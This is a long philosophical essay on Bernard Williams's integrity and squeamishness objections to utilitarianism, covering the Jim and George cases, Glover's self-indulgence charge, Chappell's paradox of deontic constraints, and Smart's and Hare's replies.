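The principle is open to doubt, because it is hard to see why distress should matter when it comes from a factual mistake but not when it comes from a moral one. If a false rumour makes a patient terrified of a harmless injection, his fear is just as unpleasant as if the rumour were true, and a nurse who could calm him in a minute should do it. Traditional utilitarians have prided themselves on counting every kind of happiness and unhappiness. One of them might go on counting the majority's discomfort while hoping that other bad effects of removing people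 will always outweigh it. Williams's example makes this position uncomfortable but not inconsistent.

Which view the utilitarian takes hardly matters for Jim, because nineteen lives outweigh his distress anyway. It matters more for George, who would be doing work he hates every day, perhaps for decades. A utilitarian would weigh that against the relief to his wife and children and the slower pace of the research, which are real benefits but less decisive than nineteen lives.

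### From feelings to actions

Williams also argued that utilitarianism alienates people from their actions. He began with Pedro, the soldier who will do the shooting if Jim refuses. The relatives of the dead could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths, but the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Jim's refusal gives Pedro the opportunity to kill twenty people but does not make him do it.

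In *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* (2024), Nikhil Venkatesh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, imagines that Pedro is not there and that Jim must choose between shooting one person and shooting twenty. Apart from side effects such as who feels guilty, a utilitarian has to regard Jim's refusal in the original story as just as bad as shooting all twenty in the version without Pedro.

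John Harris discussed responsibility and integrity together in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974), published a year after the book. A critic could try to separate the two by saying that Pedro is a murderer and that Jim is also answerable for letting the murders happen. This doesn't excuse Pedro, and it isn't obvious why it should damage Jim's integrity. Williams accepted part of this. He thought it would be inadequate for Jim to answer the captain's offer by saying that it was none of his business. He wanted to criticise negative responsibility differently, by asking what happens to Jim's own aims when Pedro's aims determine what Jim must do.

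Williams called such aims projects. They include feeding one's family, pursuing one's tastes, supporting a cause, and acting on a hatred of cruelty or killing. Utilitarians need people to have projects, because the project of making people happy would have nothing to work on if nobody wanted anything else, and because people become happy largely by being absorbed in things other than happiness. Williams called the projects that people take most seriously their commitments. Venkatesh illustrates the difference with opera. A person who enjoys the tunes has a taste, while an opera lover who studies the form, follows new productions and argues for its value may have a commitment, because opera has become part of who she is.

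A utilitarian must treat his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among many. Whether he may act on them depends on the total satisfaction that would result, and so partly on what other people are trying to do. On this view, George has to join a weapons laboratory because his rival for the job is keen, and the case for joining would be much weaker if the rival were lazy. Williams thought it absurd to demand that a man step aside from something he has built his life around whenever other people's projects change the total. The demand would cut him off from the convictions that his actions come from, and so would be "an attack on his integrity".

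As with squeamishness, Williams argued that once a man thinks of his convictions as something it would be painful to lose, he is already looking at them from the outside, and in any serious case other people's interests will outweigh that pain. He therefore rejected the reading that giving up a commitment is very painful and that utilitarians underestimate the pain.

Interpreters disagree about what kind of loss Williams had in mind. Samuel Scheffler proposed that morality should give people a prerogative to favour their own projects to some extent, even when they could do more good by dropping them. Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, argues that this misses Williams's point, which concerns people's ethical judgements and not their private desires. Marshall's reading fits George well, since George objects to the work because he thinks it is wrong, not because he would rather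 pursue a project of his own. It also makes the argument about actions a continuation of the argument about feelings, since in both cases the utilitarian asks someone to treat his moral judgement as merely a fact about himself.

### The verdicts

Williams said that the utilitarian solution to George's case "would be wrong" from the perspective he had been describing. He called Jim's case "different, and harder", and supposed that the utilitarian was "probably right" about it. He didn't argue for either verdict at length, and said that his remarks about integrity did not by themselves solve such dilemmas. Venkatesh notes that Williams later denied trying to disprove a theory by counter-example. According to a chapter in a book on Williams, *Critique of utilitarianism* (2006), he also came to regret "an excess of polemical assertiveness" in the essay but never gave up its claims.

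Williams suggested some reasons why the cases differ. One is that Jim should ask how far his objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. Another is about how much it matters that the people in danger are actual and present. Jim's captives are standing in front of him, while George's work would endanger people only in a war that may never happen, and those people may never exist.

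Venkatesh adds that if George accepts, developing these weapons becomes one of his own projects, whereas Jim would shoot to serve someone else's aim, which reduces Jim's responsibility. George would also have to keep choosing the work for years, while Jim would act once under extreme pressure. These differences seem real, but they would not persuade a utilitarian. They also do not show that George is right to refuse if the rival's weapons will kill many more people than George's would.

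Williams wanted Jim to try first to understand his reactions, rather than discount them or merely add them to a sum. He admitted that Jim would probably not have time for this, and that it might not even be decent to stand in the square reflecting on the value of human life. The sight of the captives might simply move Jim to act, and Williams suspected that acting in this way was very often a good thing.

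### Whether a utilitarian can have commitments

Venkatesh reconstructs Williams's objection as a claim about psychology:

1. Nobody can be committed to a project while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
2. People who accept utilitarianism regard all their projects impartially and as dispensable.
3. So people who accept utilitarianism cannot have commitments.

People who regard a project impartially value it no more because it is theirs. Regarding it as dispensable is different, because it means treating giving it up as one of the ordinary options. A committed person may sometimes have to give up a project, but has to think in an unfamiliar and disturbing way to reach that decision.

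The best-known answer comes from the American philosopher Peter Railton, who shared some of Williams's worries in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He described a husband, John, who explains his devotion to his wife by saying that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. John is kind and sincere, but his wife might reasonably be hurt. Railton thought John's affection had been reduced to a mere "feeling", because real affection includes ways of thinking about and seeing the other person. Here he agreed with Williams about what feelings are.

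Railton denied that utilitarians had to be like John, because their standard of right action need not be their way of making decisions. He distinguished "objective" consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, from "subjective" consequentialists, who hold that people should always try to work out which act that is and then do it. An objective consequentialist may do more good by not calculating, just as a tennis player who wants to win may play better by concentrating on the game.

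Railton's example is Juan, who does things for his wife Linda because he loves her. They live apart and normally meet every other week, but one week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her. He knows that he could have done more good by spending the fare on a well in a village hit by drought. Railton's objective consequentialist says that Juan did the wrong thing. But a Juan who would have stayed at home and sent the money might have been more cynical and self-centred, and might have done less good over his whole life. So it may be best for him to have a character that sometimes leads him to do what he knows is wrong by this standard.

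This is a problem for Williams's dilemma, which treats Jim as someone who either sees his horror as a utilitarian would or does not. A person like Juan accepts the utilitarian standard, yet his feelings still move him as reasons and not as items in a calculation. If a critic calls him squeamish for refusing to shoot, he could agree that the refusal was wrong without regretting that he is the kind of man who refuses. Smart would have accepted this, since he too judged acts separately from motives.

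Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley think the alienation remains. In *Indirect Consequentialism, Friendship, and the Problem of Alienation* (1995), they argue that the conditions under which someone would end a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. A friend who never thinks about the general good, but would drop you if the friendship stopped serving it, may not be the kind of friend you thought he was. Similarly, George's opposition to chemical weapons would be strange if he held it only as long as holding it did the most good.

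Railton's partial answer is that nearly every commitment has conditions. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although at most one of those commitments could take priority when they conflicted. A friendship can be real even if it would not survive certain betrayals. On his view, the test is whether the person or cause gives you a reason to act without your having to think of some further goal. This is a good reply to the first premise of the psychological argument, because it shows that you can be committed to something and still be prepared to give it up under some conditions. But it doesn't show that commitment is compatible with every condition, and Cocking and Oakley object to the particular condition that a consequentialist imposes.

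Andrew Sneddon argues in *Feeling Utilitarian* (2003) that Railton's distinction cannot fully answer Williams without a better account of moral psychology. He finds the beginnings of one in Mill, who thought that education could shape a person's conscience. If people were raised to see the world in a way that was sensitive to everyone's happiness, their feelings would conflict less often with the utilitarian standard. A Jim raised this way might be most horrified at the thought of walking away. He would suffer no alienation if he shot, but only because he would lack the feelings that Williams was writing about.

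Sarah Conly also defended utilitarians. Her dissertation, *Utilitarianism and Individuality* (1982), argues that utilitarianism need not endanger integrity, undercut autonomy or prevent people from being individuals, and she published an article on utilitarianism and integrity the following year. One reason to agree with her is that utilitarianism can itself be a commitment. Someone who has spent thirty years trying to relieve suffering acts on her deepest convictions when she follows the utilitarian calculation, and might betray them by ignoring it. Venkatesh makes this point when he says Williams wrongly contrasted a man's own decision with the one utilitarianism requires. This does not answer the objection in George's case, though, because his deepest conviction is a different one.

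Venkatesh adds a calculation in George's favour. George's opposition to these weapons influences how he votes, which marches he joins and what he says to his friends, and it may do so for decades. In the job he would hear more arguments for the weapons, he would probably be unable to campaign against them, and his income would depend on them. If the work wore down his opposition, whatever good it would have done would be lost. A utilitarian therefore has more reason to let George refuse than the original story suggests. But George did not say that he was protecting his future usefulness as a protester, and the argument would fail if his protests were going to be ineffective.

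### Emergencies

Elizabeth Ashford argued in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000) that a valuable conception of integrity commits us to extremely demanding obligations in the current state of the world. She claimed that this holds on any plausible view of our obligations, including Williams's. As Venkatesh explains her reasoning, any plausible moral theory will tell people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and emergencies are common because extreme poverty exists alongside great wealth in a closely connected world.

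An opera lover who steps over a bleeding man to reach her seat is faithful to opera, but few people would admire her integrity. If the man is in another country and she could save him with the price of her ticket, it is not obvious that she has a better excuse. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* replies to Ashford by rejecting the analogy between rescuing a particular person on the spot and a general duty to help humanity. Williams's remark about people who are actual and present suggests a similar distinction, although he raised it as a question and did not say how much their presence should count.

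Ashford's argument weakens integrity as an excuse more than it weakens the dilemma about squeamishness. If she is right, George and Jim cannot justify refusing just by saying how deeply they are committed, since deep commitments often have to give way when lives are at stake. Williams had already accepted something like this about Jim. But to show that a commitment should give way, a critic has to point to the lives at stake and explain why this agent must save them by these means. Calling the agent's reluctance a weakness adds nothing to that explanation.

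### How much authority the feeling has

Williams's reply leaves open whether the person who refuses is right. Calling Jim squeamish doesn't refute his thought, but he needs more than his horror to show that it is true.

The prejudiced majority's revulsion, like Jim's reluctance, is more than an unpleasant sensation, because it expresses a thought about what is right. If asked, the majority would say that the minority does not belong there. If a visitor told them to get over their discomfort, they could complain, as Jim could, that he had not addressed their view. He would then have to address it, which would be easy because the minority is doing no harm. A feeling that expresses a moral thought is therefore entitled to a hearing, but the thought may turn out to be worthless.

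Railton gave further reasons not to trust every deep feeling. Strong affection can lead a parent to favour one child unfairly. People often form their most important projects when young, within a particular family, class or culture, and he thought that people who never examine these projects lose some of their autonomy. He pointed out that women's demands for equality had disrupted many men's life projects. Those men may have felt alienated, but this was a poor reason to deny women equality.

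George's reaction contains at least two thoughts. He thinks that chemical and biological weapons are bad, and the older chemist does not really disagree. He also thinks that he should not be one of the people who make them, even if someone else will make them faster. The critic is really objecting to this second thought, which Williams defended by saying that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. A utilitarian can reject that idea, but he needs an argument about responsibility, and George's discomfort is irrelevant to that argument.

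A feeling that proves nothing might still be evidence, if people have it more often about wrong acts than about acceptable ones. Suppose someone feels a certain kind of revulsion at 90% of the wrong acts she considers and 30% of the acceptable ones. If she thought beforehand that an act was as likely to be wrong as not, the revulsion should raise her estimate of the chance that it is wrong to 75%. The figures are invented, and no one knows the real ones, but they show that a fallible feeling can be worth consulting.

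They also suggest why Jim's horror may be weaker evidence than he thinks that shooting is wrong. Almost any decent man would be horrified at having to shoot a bound captive, whether or not it was right. If he would feel this horror in 99% of the cases where shooting was wrong and 98% of those where it was right, feeling it should barely change his opinion. He would have to ask what horrifies him, as Williams recommended. If it is mainly that the people against the wall are going to die, his horror is a reason to accept the captain's offer. If it is that he would be killing a helpless man, he has a reason to refuse, but he also has to consider that the captives are begging him to do it.

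## Self-indulgence: when refusal is about one's own clean hands

People often excuse their part in something bad by saying that somebody else would have done it anyway. "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines this excuse. In one of its main examples, a scientist is offered the same kind of work as George and says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he turns it down. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could say the same. Few of us would accept the excuse from the killer, but people who judge acts by their consequences find it hard to explain why not.

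Glover first looked for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses on principle may make such research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, which Glover took seriously because he thought people need some self-respect to behave morally at all. But he admitted that these effects won't always be large enough. An obscure scientist with a big family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

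Some people would still refuse, for a reason Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle. The name comes from the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, in which he said that a brave person can at least take no part in lies, even if lies enter the world and rule it. Someone who holds this principle can agree that chemical weapons are bad only because of what they do to people, but still refuse to bring about those effects himself.

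Glover objected that such a person keeps his hands clean while other people will probably suffer for it. He called this a possessive attitude to one's own virtue, and illustrated it with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. Her one good deed in life was giving a beggar an onion, so God lets her guardian angel hold out an onion and pull her to paradise by it. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. It breaks and she falls back in.

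Glover also answered Williams's claim that a man who discounts his moral feelings loses his integrity. When Glover hears about medical experiments on animals, he may feel strong revulsion, then think about what the research achieves and decide that his reaction was excessive. He has weighed one feeling against others, and he is still the same person. Glover also doubted that we can easily tell moral feelings from other kinds. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and the guilt may feel just like a believer's.

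Glover's last objection was that the Solzhenitsyn principle assumes that doing harm is worse than deliberately letting the same harm happen. In a version of Jim's case without the nineteen captives he could save, the principle implies that shooting one man would be much worse than refusing while knowing that a soldier will shoot that same man. Glover expected a closer look at the usual arguments for this assumption to make us more sceptical of it. But many deontologists accept the assumption, so they will think he has only described their view.

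Glover thought we are drawn to the principle partly because we admire people like Solzhenitsyn and then assume they act rightly. But we also admire people with conflicting principles, and they can't all be right. Glover thought that if Jim refuses and says he just can't bring himself to do it, we see a fine trait that has too strong a hold on him. But if Jim says he read an interesting article by Bernard Williams before his trip, and so understands that he should keep his integrity even if nineteen more people die, Glover said the story of the onion applies to him.

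### A charge about motives

In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams took up Glover's phrase and asked what the accusation adds to the complaint that a refusal has bad results. If "self-indulgent" only meant that someone had, for moral reasons, knowingly done less good than he could, utilitarians would be repeating themselves. They use the word because it names a fault that other people already recognise. Williams thought the fault lay in a particular kind of motive, so anyone who makes the charge is claiming to know why the agent refused.

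He wanted to discuss cases where the agent can be practically certain that refusing will lead to something worse. Some opponents of utilitarianism always reply that people who make threats can't be trusted to keep their word, which he called "a cop-out". The reply also doesn't help in a case like Jim's. If the captain breaks his word and kills everyone, twenty people die, the same number as if Jim had refused. Going only by the number of deaths, Jim should shoot if there is any chance that the captain is honest.

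Acting against utility is not enough to make someone self-indulgent. Williams gave the example of a man who bravely does what he takes to be his duty and dies in a project that does more harm than good. He may have been foolish, but it would be odd to call him self-indulgent.

A person can also be self-indulgent while doing what utilitarianism recommends. Williams imagined someone who abandons a person who depends on him for the general welfare. Suppose a man stops paying for his disabled brother's care and gives the money to a charity that can do more good with it. He may have calculated correctly, but if he doesn't seem to care much about the people the charity helps, we might suspect that he mainly enjoys being the sort of man who doesn't let sentiment get in the way. As Williams described it, the suspicion is that such a person cares less about other people than about "himself caring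 about other people".

Williams distinguished two levels of motive. A first-order motive is directed at something in the world, such as a friend who needs help. A second-order motive is directed at oneself as someone who has such motives. In his example, taken from the legend of the lovers Tristan and Isolde, a man may do something reckless because he loves Isolde or because he wants to think of himself as a great Tristan. In moral self-indulgence, the agent's concern for his own generosity or purity similarly replaces concern for the people affected.

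Not every thought about virtue is self-indulgent. Someone who isn't sure what to do might ask what a generous person would do, and then do it. Williams found this an odd way to deliberate but not a self-indulgent one, because the person is thinking about an imaginary generous person rather than admiring himself. Knowing that one is generous isn't a fault either, as long as that knowledge isn't what moves one to act. Williams held that generous people don't normally reason from the premise that they are generous, and suggested that they start from something more like "I want to help".

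This account weakens the charge as an argument for utilitarianism. Williams argued that caring about others is not the same as being a utilitarian, since a friend who acts from loyalty is also thinking about someone else. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent even though he counts himself as only one person among many, if he is thinking mostly about how impartial he is.

### Integrity and "not through me"

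Glover's joke about the well-read Jim depends on treating integrity as a reason for refusing, but Williams denied that it was one. He thought people show integrity when they act from the dispositions and motives that are most deeply their own. Integrity doesn't give them a motive, as generosity does, or help them act on motives they already have, as courage does. If it were a separate motive, a person acting on it would have to be thinking about himself and his character, and the charge of self-indulgence would be hard to avoid.

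So George, if he has integrity, refuses because he opposes chemical weapons, not to preserve his integrity, just as a good carpenter shows skill by attending to the wood. Williams added that parents can't teach integrity directly. They can only bring up a child to care about something and to have the strength of character to live by it. Williams never recommended integrity as a reason for refusing, so he and Glover could agree about a Jim who refuses for the sake of his integrity.

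Marshall reads Williams as making the even weaker claim that integrity belongs to anyone whose motives are their own and reasonably stable over time. On this reading, one person can't have more of it than another. This fits Williams's denial that integrity is a virtue, but is harder to reconcile with his calling it "an admirable human property", since we don't usually admire people for something nearly everyone has.

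Williams said something similar about "not through me". A person who says this is certainly thinking about himself, but he hasn't yet told us why he won't do the act. He may be afraid of being polluted by it, in which case we might call him a coward. He may be too proud to let anyone manoeuvre him into something by giving him reasons to do it, but Williams thought that pride alone could not justify refusing when innocent people would suffer for it. Or he may have some other objection to the act, and be adding that threats and other people's example won't change his mind. Williams liked Glover's name for this thought but said the thought "should not be regarded as a principle".

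### Three doctors

These distinctions suggest a test, though Williams did not propose one. Suppose three prison doctors, Marta, Tomas and Ilse, each refuse to certify a prisoner as fit for a brutal interrogation. In each case another doctor will sign instead and allow rougher treatment than they would have. Marta refuses because of what the interrogators will do to the prisoner. Tomas refuses because he feels that signing would leave a stain on him. Ilse refuses because signing would conflict with her image of herself as a doctor who stands up to tyrants.

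Since all three say "not through me", we have to ask what else they would do or want:

| | Marta (the prisoner) | Tomas (the stain) | Ilse (her self-image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other doctor signs | She looks for a way to stop the interrogation | He is relieved that it wasn't him | She has what she wanted |
| The prisoner begs for her or his signature, because the other doctor is worse | She has to think again | The stain would be the same | She wonders which choice is the nobler one |
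| A drug would erase all memory of having signed | It wouldn't help the prisoner | It wouldn't remove the stain, only his knowledge of it | It would remove much of her objection |

What the doctors do after refusing is probably the best evidence of their motives, because it doesn't depend on what they say about themselves. If Marta rings a lawyer, warns the prisoner's family and keeps asking what has happened to him, she is acting like someone who cares about him. If she goes home satisfied, we may begin to doubt that she does. But this evidence can also mislead. Marta may be too frightened to do more, or unable to. Ilse might ring the lawyer because she wants to act like the heroine of her own story.

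The prisoner's plea doesn't prove that Marta's refusal is self-indulgent. She might keep refusing because she thinks a doctor who helps torturers betrays her patient even when he asks her to help. Her reason would still be about what she owes him. Her refusal would be more suspicious if his plea didn't trouble her at all.

Williams gave some weight to whether the person suffers for refusing. If Ilse loses her career and goes to prison, it is harder to believe that she refused only to enjoy her own nobility. He thought a person could suffer for refusing and still admire his own virtue, but that there was less room for such admiration. Suffering is less help in telling Marta from Tomas, since people will endure a great deal to avoid what they see as defilement. It also matters who suffers. Jim can refuse without any material loss to himself, and the captives suffer instead. George gives up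 a salary he needs, but his wife and children bear part of the loss, so his sacrifice is weaker evidence against self-indulgence than it would be if he lived alone.

Williams warned that it isn't "in the least easy" to tell how much each kind of motive is at work, in someone else's case or in one's own, and he thought these were very different problems. We have to guess other people's motives from what they do, and looking inward may not settle our own because real motives are mixed. Williams allowed that people may need a certain amount of self-esteem to acquire virtuous motives, so Marta's concern for prisoners may have developed alongside some pride in being a caring doctor.

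Examining our motives can also change them. When Marta asks herself whether she is refusing for the prisoner's sake or her own, her attention shifts from him to herself. Williams suggested that thinking about one's own virtue may strengthen some virtues, perhaps courage, but tends to destroy the first-order motive in others. If so, a doctor who constantly checks herself for self-indulgence may become self-indulgent.

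Showing that someone refused out of self-indulgence would not settle whether the refusal was right. If Ilse refuses out of vanity and Marta out of concern for the prisoner, they still refuse the same thing with the same results. We may think less of Ilse, but it doesn't follow that she should have signed.

### What should everyone else hope for?

A critic can set aside Jim's motives and ask what other people should want him to do. The captives want him to shoot. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, raises a general objection of this kind. It argues that the difference between doing harm and allowing it does not matter in the right way to the people who may suffer the harm.

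Constraints have long puzzled philosophers. In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) distinguishes interpretations of the puzzle that focus on concern, goals, preferences and value. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, developed a version about preferences. He published an early sketch, *A New Paradox of Deontology*, in 2020 and the finished paper in the journal *Free & Equal* in 2025.

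Chappell asks how we should feel about violating someone's rights when doing so would have the best results. "Robust" deontologists think bystanders should generally hope the agent respects the constraint against it. "Quiet" deontologists think the constraint gives a reason only to the agent, so everyone else can hope he breaks it. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* (2025), his summary of the paper, Chappell says an advantage of the robust view is that it avoids any suspicion of self-indulgence or a fetish for clean hands. If a person's dignity forbids Jim to use that person as a means, others should presumably respect that dignity too, and not silently hope that Jim violates it.

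He then argues that the robust view is untenable. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), an earlier draft, he compares four outcomes, two of them taken from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. Five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a sixth person, the protagonist, may be able to stop them by killing another innocent person.

- **Five Killings:** the protagonist does nothing, and the five victims die.
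- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** he kills one person, and this saves the five.
- **Failed Prevention:** he kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- **Six Killings:** he murders someone for no good reason, and the five die as well.

A robust deontologist prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But suppose the protagonist kills the one. Now that she is dead, we should care very much whether he succeeds in saving the other five. Chappell says we should care about this more than about preventing a single ordinary murder, since five lives are at stake.

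If Six Killings scores 0 and each ordinary murder that doesn't happen adds one point, Five Killings scores 1. The robust deontologist can't rank One Killing to Prevent Five above Five Killings, so One Killing to Prevent Five scores at most 1. Failed Prevention scores at least 0, because killing someone in a failed attempt to save five people is surely no worse than killing her for no reason. Success can therefore score at most one point more than failure, even though it saves five lives.

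The deontologist might reply that killing a person as a means is much worse than ordinary murder. But to keep success five points above failure, she would have to give Failed Prevention a score of −4 or less. A failed rescue would then be worse than a pointless murder by the equivalent of four more murders, which is hard to believe.

She might do better to deny that we need a single ranking. Before the killing, a bystander compares things the protagonist might do, and hopes he won't kill. Afterwards, the bystander compares things that might happen to the five, and hopes they live. Both hopes seem natural. But anyone who gives this reply has to give up the assumption that if we prefer A to B, and B to C, we should prefer A to C. They would also need to explain why the five people's survival should matter so much more once the protagonist has killed someone.

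The argument is harsher when applied to Jim. If he shoots one person, the other nineteen live if the captain keeps his word and die if he doesn't. Suppose a bystander hopes that Jim refuses, even if the captain would keep his word. She must then rank refusal above a successful bargain, and a successful bargain above a failed one by nineteen lives. But refusal and a failed bargain both leave all twenty dead, and differ only in whether Jim or Pedro shot one of them. She is therefore committed to thinking that this difference matters at least as much as nineteen lives.

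The 2025 *Preference and Prevention* allows deontologists to keep their constraints if they become quiet and give up the assumption that a constraint can matter only if we should generally want people to respect it. Jim could then be right to refuse while everybody else was right to hope that he would shoot. In the abstract for a 2022 talk with the same title, Chappell still made that assumption and concluded that we must reject constraints.

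Chappell thinks this makes morality "lamentable", because an ideal observer would hope that people fail to do what is right. He also thinks it leaves deontologists with no good reason to persuade others of their view. A follow-up post, *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, describes a majority vote on whether a robot will push a man in front of a trolley to save more people. The post argues that quiet deontologists should abstain and let the consequentialists win.

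One reader replied that a quiet deontologist can have a good reason to argue against consequentialism in public, because violating someone's rights rarely does the most good, as utilitarians often admit. Chappell broadly agreed. He said he had been discussing ideal agents, and that quiet deontologists could coherently promote their view in some contexts because people are unreliable. He still doubted that the reply would extend to public policy, and thought that most deontologists hadn't considered where it holds.

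A reason that belongs to only one person is also not strange in general. If you have promised to meet a friend at noon, a stranger who wants your help can hope that you forget, but you should still go. Constraints are harder to explain this way, because they are supposed to protect the victim, and it is odd that only the would-be killer should have to care about that protection. A quiet deontologist could answer that the victim and her family have every reason to care. But that answer isn't available in Jim's case, because the captives are asking him to shoot.

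George's case is easier for the quiet view. People who fear chemical weapons might hope he takes the job and slows the research, and still think he does nothing wrong by refusing. They would be hoping for a favour, and they could be disappointed in the result without accusing him of caring too much about keeping his own hands clean.

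## Why a utilitarian may want people to keep the aversion

Smart accepted that a sheriff who could prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man ought to frame him, but thought we should probably dislike and fear any man who could do it. In his half of Smart and Williams, he explained that the sheriff would be dangerous because the act would show "a toughness and lack of squeamishness". People are selfish as well as benevolent, and a man who can have an innocent person executed to save a town may also be able to do it to win an election. Smart concluded that a utilitarian might consistently want to live among people too squeamish to do the useful thing in such extreme cases, and might even prefer to be squeamish himself.

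Suppose a country has 10,000 sheriffs, and one of them will someday be able to save 200 lives only by framing an innocent man. If all of them are capable of this, that sheriff will save 199 lives on balance. But if 2% of them also frame someone once for their own ends, 200 innocent people will die. The figures are invented and count only deaths, but they show how a utilitarian can think the sheriff ought to frame the man and still hope that sheriffs are incapable of it.

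### Judging the act and praising the person

Smart took the distinction behind his remark from Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whose *Methods of Ethics* he considered the best sustained account of act-utilitarianism. Sidgwick pointed out that praise itself has consequences. He wrote that when utilitarians decide what to praise, they should consider "not primarily the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise". Smart gave the example of self-love. Everyone needs some, but most people already have too much, so praising it does no good.

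This is why Smart would praise the man who unknowingly rescued Hitler, and perhaps give him a medal, although the rescue was wrong. A medal would encourage other people to save lives, which usually does good. Smart also imagined a utilitarian sailor who captures an enemy submarine commander. If the sailor's side is fighting a just war, everything the commander did skilfully was wrong. But the sailor should honour the commander, because this will inspire the sailor's own men to be equally brave and efficient.

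Smart called an act "right" if it actually had the best results, and "rational" if the agent's evidence suggested that it would. The rescuer acted rationally, since he had no idea whom he was saving. Unlike the rescuer, Jim knows that nineteen more people will probably die if he refuses to shoot, so by Smart's standards his refusal is irrational as well as wrong. A utilitarian who praises him therefore has to believe something stronger, that it is useful for people to have an aversion that holds them back even when they know the harm that will result.

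If the aversion is useful, utilitarians have a reason not to make the squeamishness charge in public, because calling Jim squeamish might make other people ashamed of a feeling that keeps their neighbours safe. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams acknowledged that utilitarians can take a person's distaste for an act as "a reassuring sign of good character". They deny only that the distaste is an adequate reason to refuse.

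### Good motives and wrong acts

Smart called a motive good if it generally leads people to do good. The American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams took the idea further in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976). A motive utilitarian judges motives by how useful it is for people to have them. Adams argued that the most useful motives will sometimes lead a person not to do the most useful act.

His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres. Jack is so absorbed that he stays too long, and as a result he misses his dinner, has to drive for hours at night and struggles to find somewhere to sleep. He would have done better to skip the less interesting parts of the building. But if Jack had cared enough about usefulness to leave on time, he would have kept asking himself whether to go, and would have enjoyed the whole visit less. So his love of art may be the better motive, even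 though it made him stay too long.

An aversion to killing could be like Jack's love of art. It affects much more of a person's life than the rare occasions when killing would save lives. Someone who has it may be gentler in an argument, and his family may be less afraid of him.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit described a mother, Clare, who out of love gives her child a benefit when she could give a stranger a much greater one. Like Railton's Juan, she acts wrongly by consequentialist standards. But Clare can reply that it would also be wrong to make herself lose this love, because the world would be worse without it. Parfit called such an act "blameless wrongdoing".

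A utilitarian could say the same about Jim if he refuses, provided that his aversion does more good than harm over his life and he can't set it aside for one morning. If Jim could shoot a man and remain as gentle as before, Clare's excuse would not help him much.

The meaning of "can't" is also unclear here. Smart counted an act as an alternative only if the agent would do it if he chose to. Jim is physically able to pull the trigger, so he could shoot if he chose. But Smart described the squeamish person as someone who cannot always "bring himself" to do the right act, which suggests that he is unable to choose it. If so, shooting may be no more the right act for Jim than lifting a car he isn't strong enough to lift. An act-utilitarian can answer that only Jim's own will stops him, but this makes it harder to excuse him by saying that he couldn't help it.

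### When to calculate

R. M. Hare turned these ideas into an account of how people should think, developed most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). As Baron (2023) explains in *Richard M. Hare*, the account has two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles from their upbringing, such as not stealing and keeping promises. At the critical level, they consider everything relevant to a choice, imagine being each person it affects, and weigh all those people's preferences as if they were their own.

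Hare thought that critical thinking leads to utilitarian conclusions when people do it properly, but that they often do it badly. For example, lovers who try to work out whether an affair would be for the best can easily convince themselves that it would. He thought people therefore need intuitive principles, although an imagined archangel who knew everything and had no human weaknesses would have no use for them.

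Torture, which Baron also discusses, illustrates when to use each level. Suppose Lena, a police inspector, is questioning a man she believes has kidnapped a child. He won't talk, and it occurs to her that she could hurt him until he does. The thought horrifies her.

That night she should trust her horror. She is tired, angry and afraid for the child, and she can't check whether this is the right man or whether he would tell the truth. If she starts estimating probabilities, she will probably settle on ones that justify what she already wants to do. On Hare's view, her upbringing has worked well if she never starts estimating.

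She should calculate when she is away from the interrogation room. Suppose that a year later she joins a committee revising police training. She should then ask how often torture produces information officers could not get otherwise, how many lives it saves, how often they would torture the wrong person, and what lasting damage it would do. Hare would also require her to accept the committee's conclusion for cases in which she was the suspect. She might decide that officers should learn to find torture unthinkable, even though she can describe a case where it would do more good than harm.

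She may also have to think critically on duty if two of her trained reactions conflict. Suppose an informant tells her where the child is after she promises never to reveal that he spoke to her, but she can get a search warrant only by naming him. She feels she must both keep her promise and save the child. Her upbringing doesn't settle which matters more, so she has to consider what will happen to the informant and to the child.

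This resembles Smart's defence of rules of thumb, but Hare's trained reactions are meant to be harder to set aside. Smart's navigator ignores the almanac once he has done the long calculation, whereas Lena's horror should be strong enough to stop her even if she has done a calculation and finds it convincing. As a result, an officer like her will let a child die in the rare case where the calculation was correct.

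### Do people trust those who refuse?

Smart's remark about the sheriff contains two empirical claims: that people would fear someone who could do the useful injustice, and that they would be right to. (He also said, as a matter of "untutored sociological observation", that utilitarians were more trustworthy than most people.) Psychologists have mostly tested the first claim.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, gave American volunteers a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A man called Adam can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. The volunteers then read two other people's opinions. One said that Adam should push the stranger because it was better to save five lives than one. The other said that killing people was just wrong, even if it had good consequences.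 In the first experiment, 195 participants rated the person who rejected the killing as more moral and more trustworthy. Both differences were slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large for psychology.

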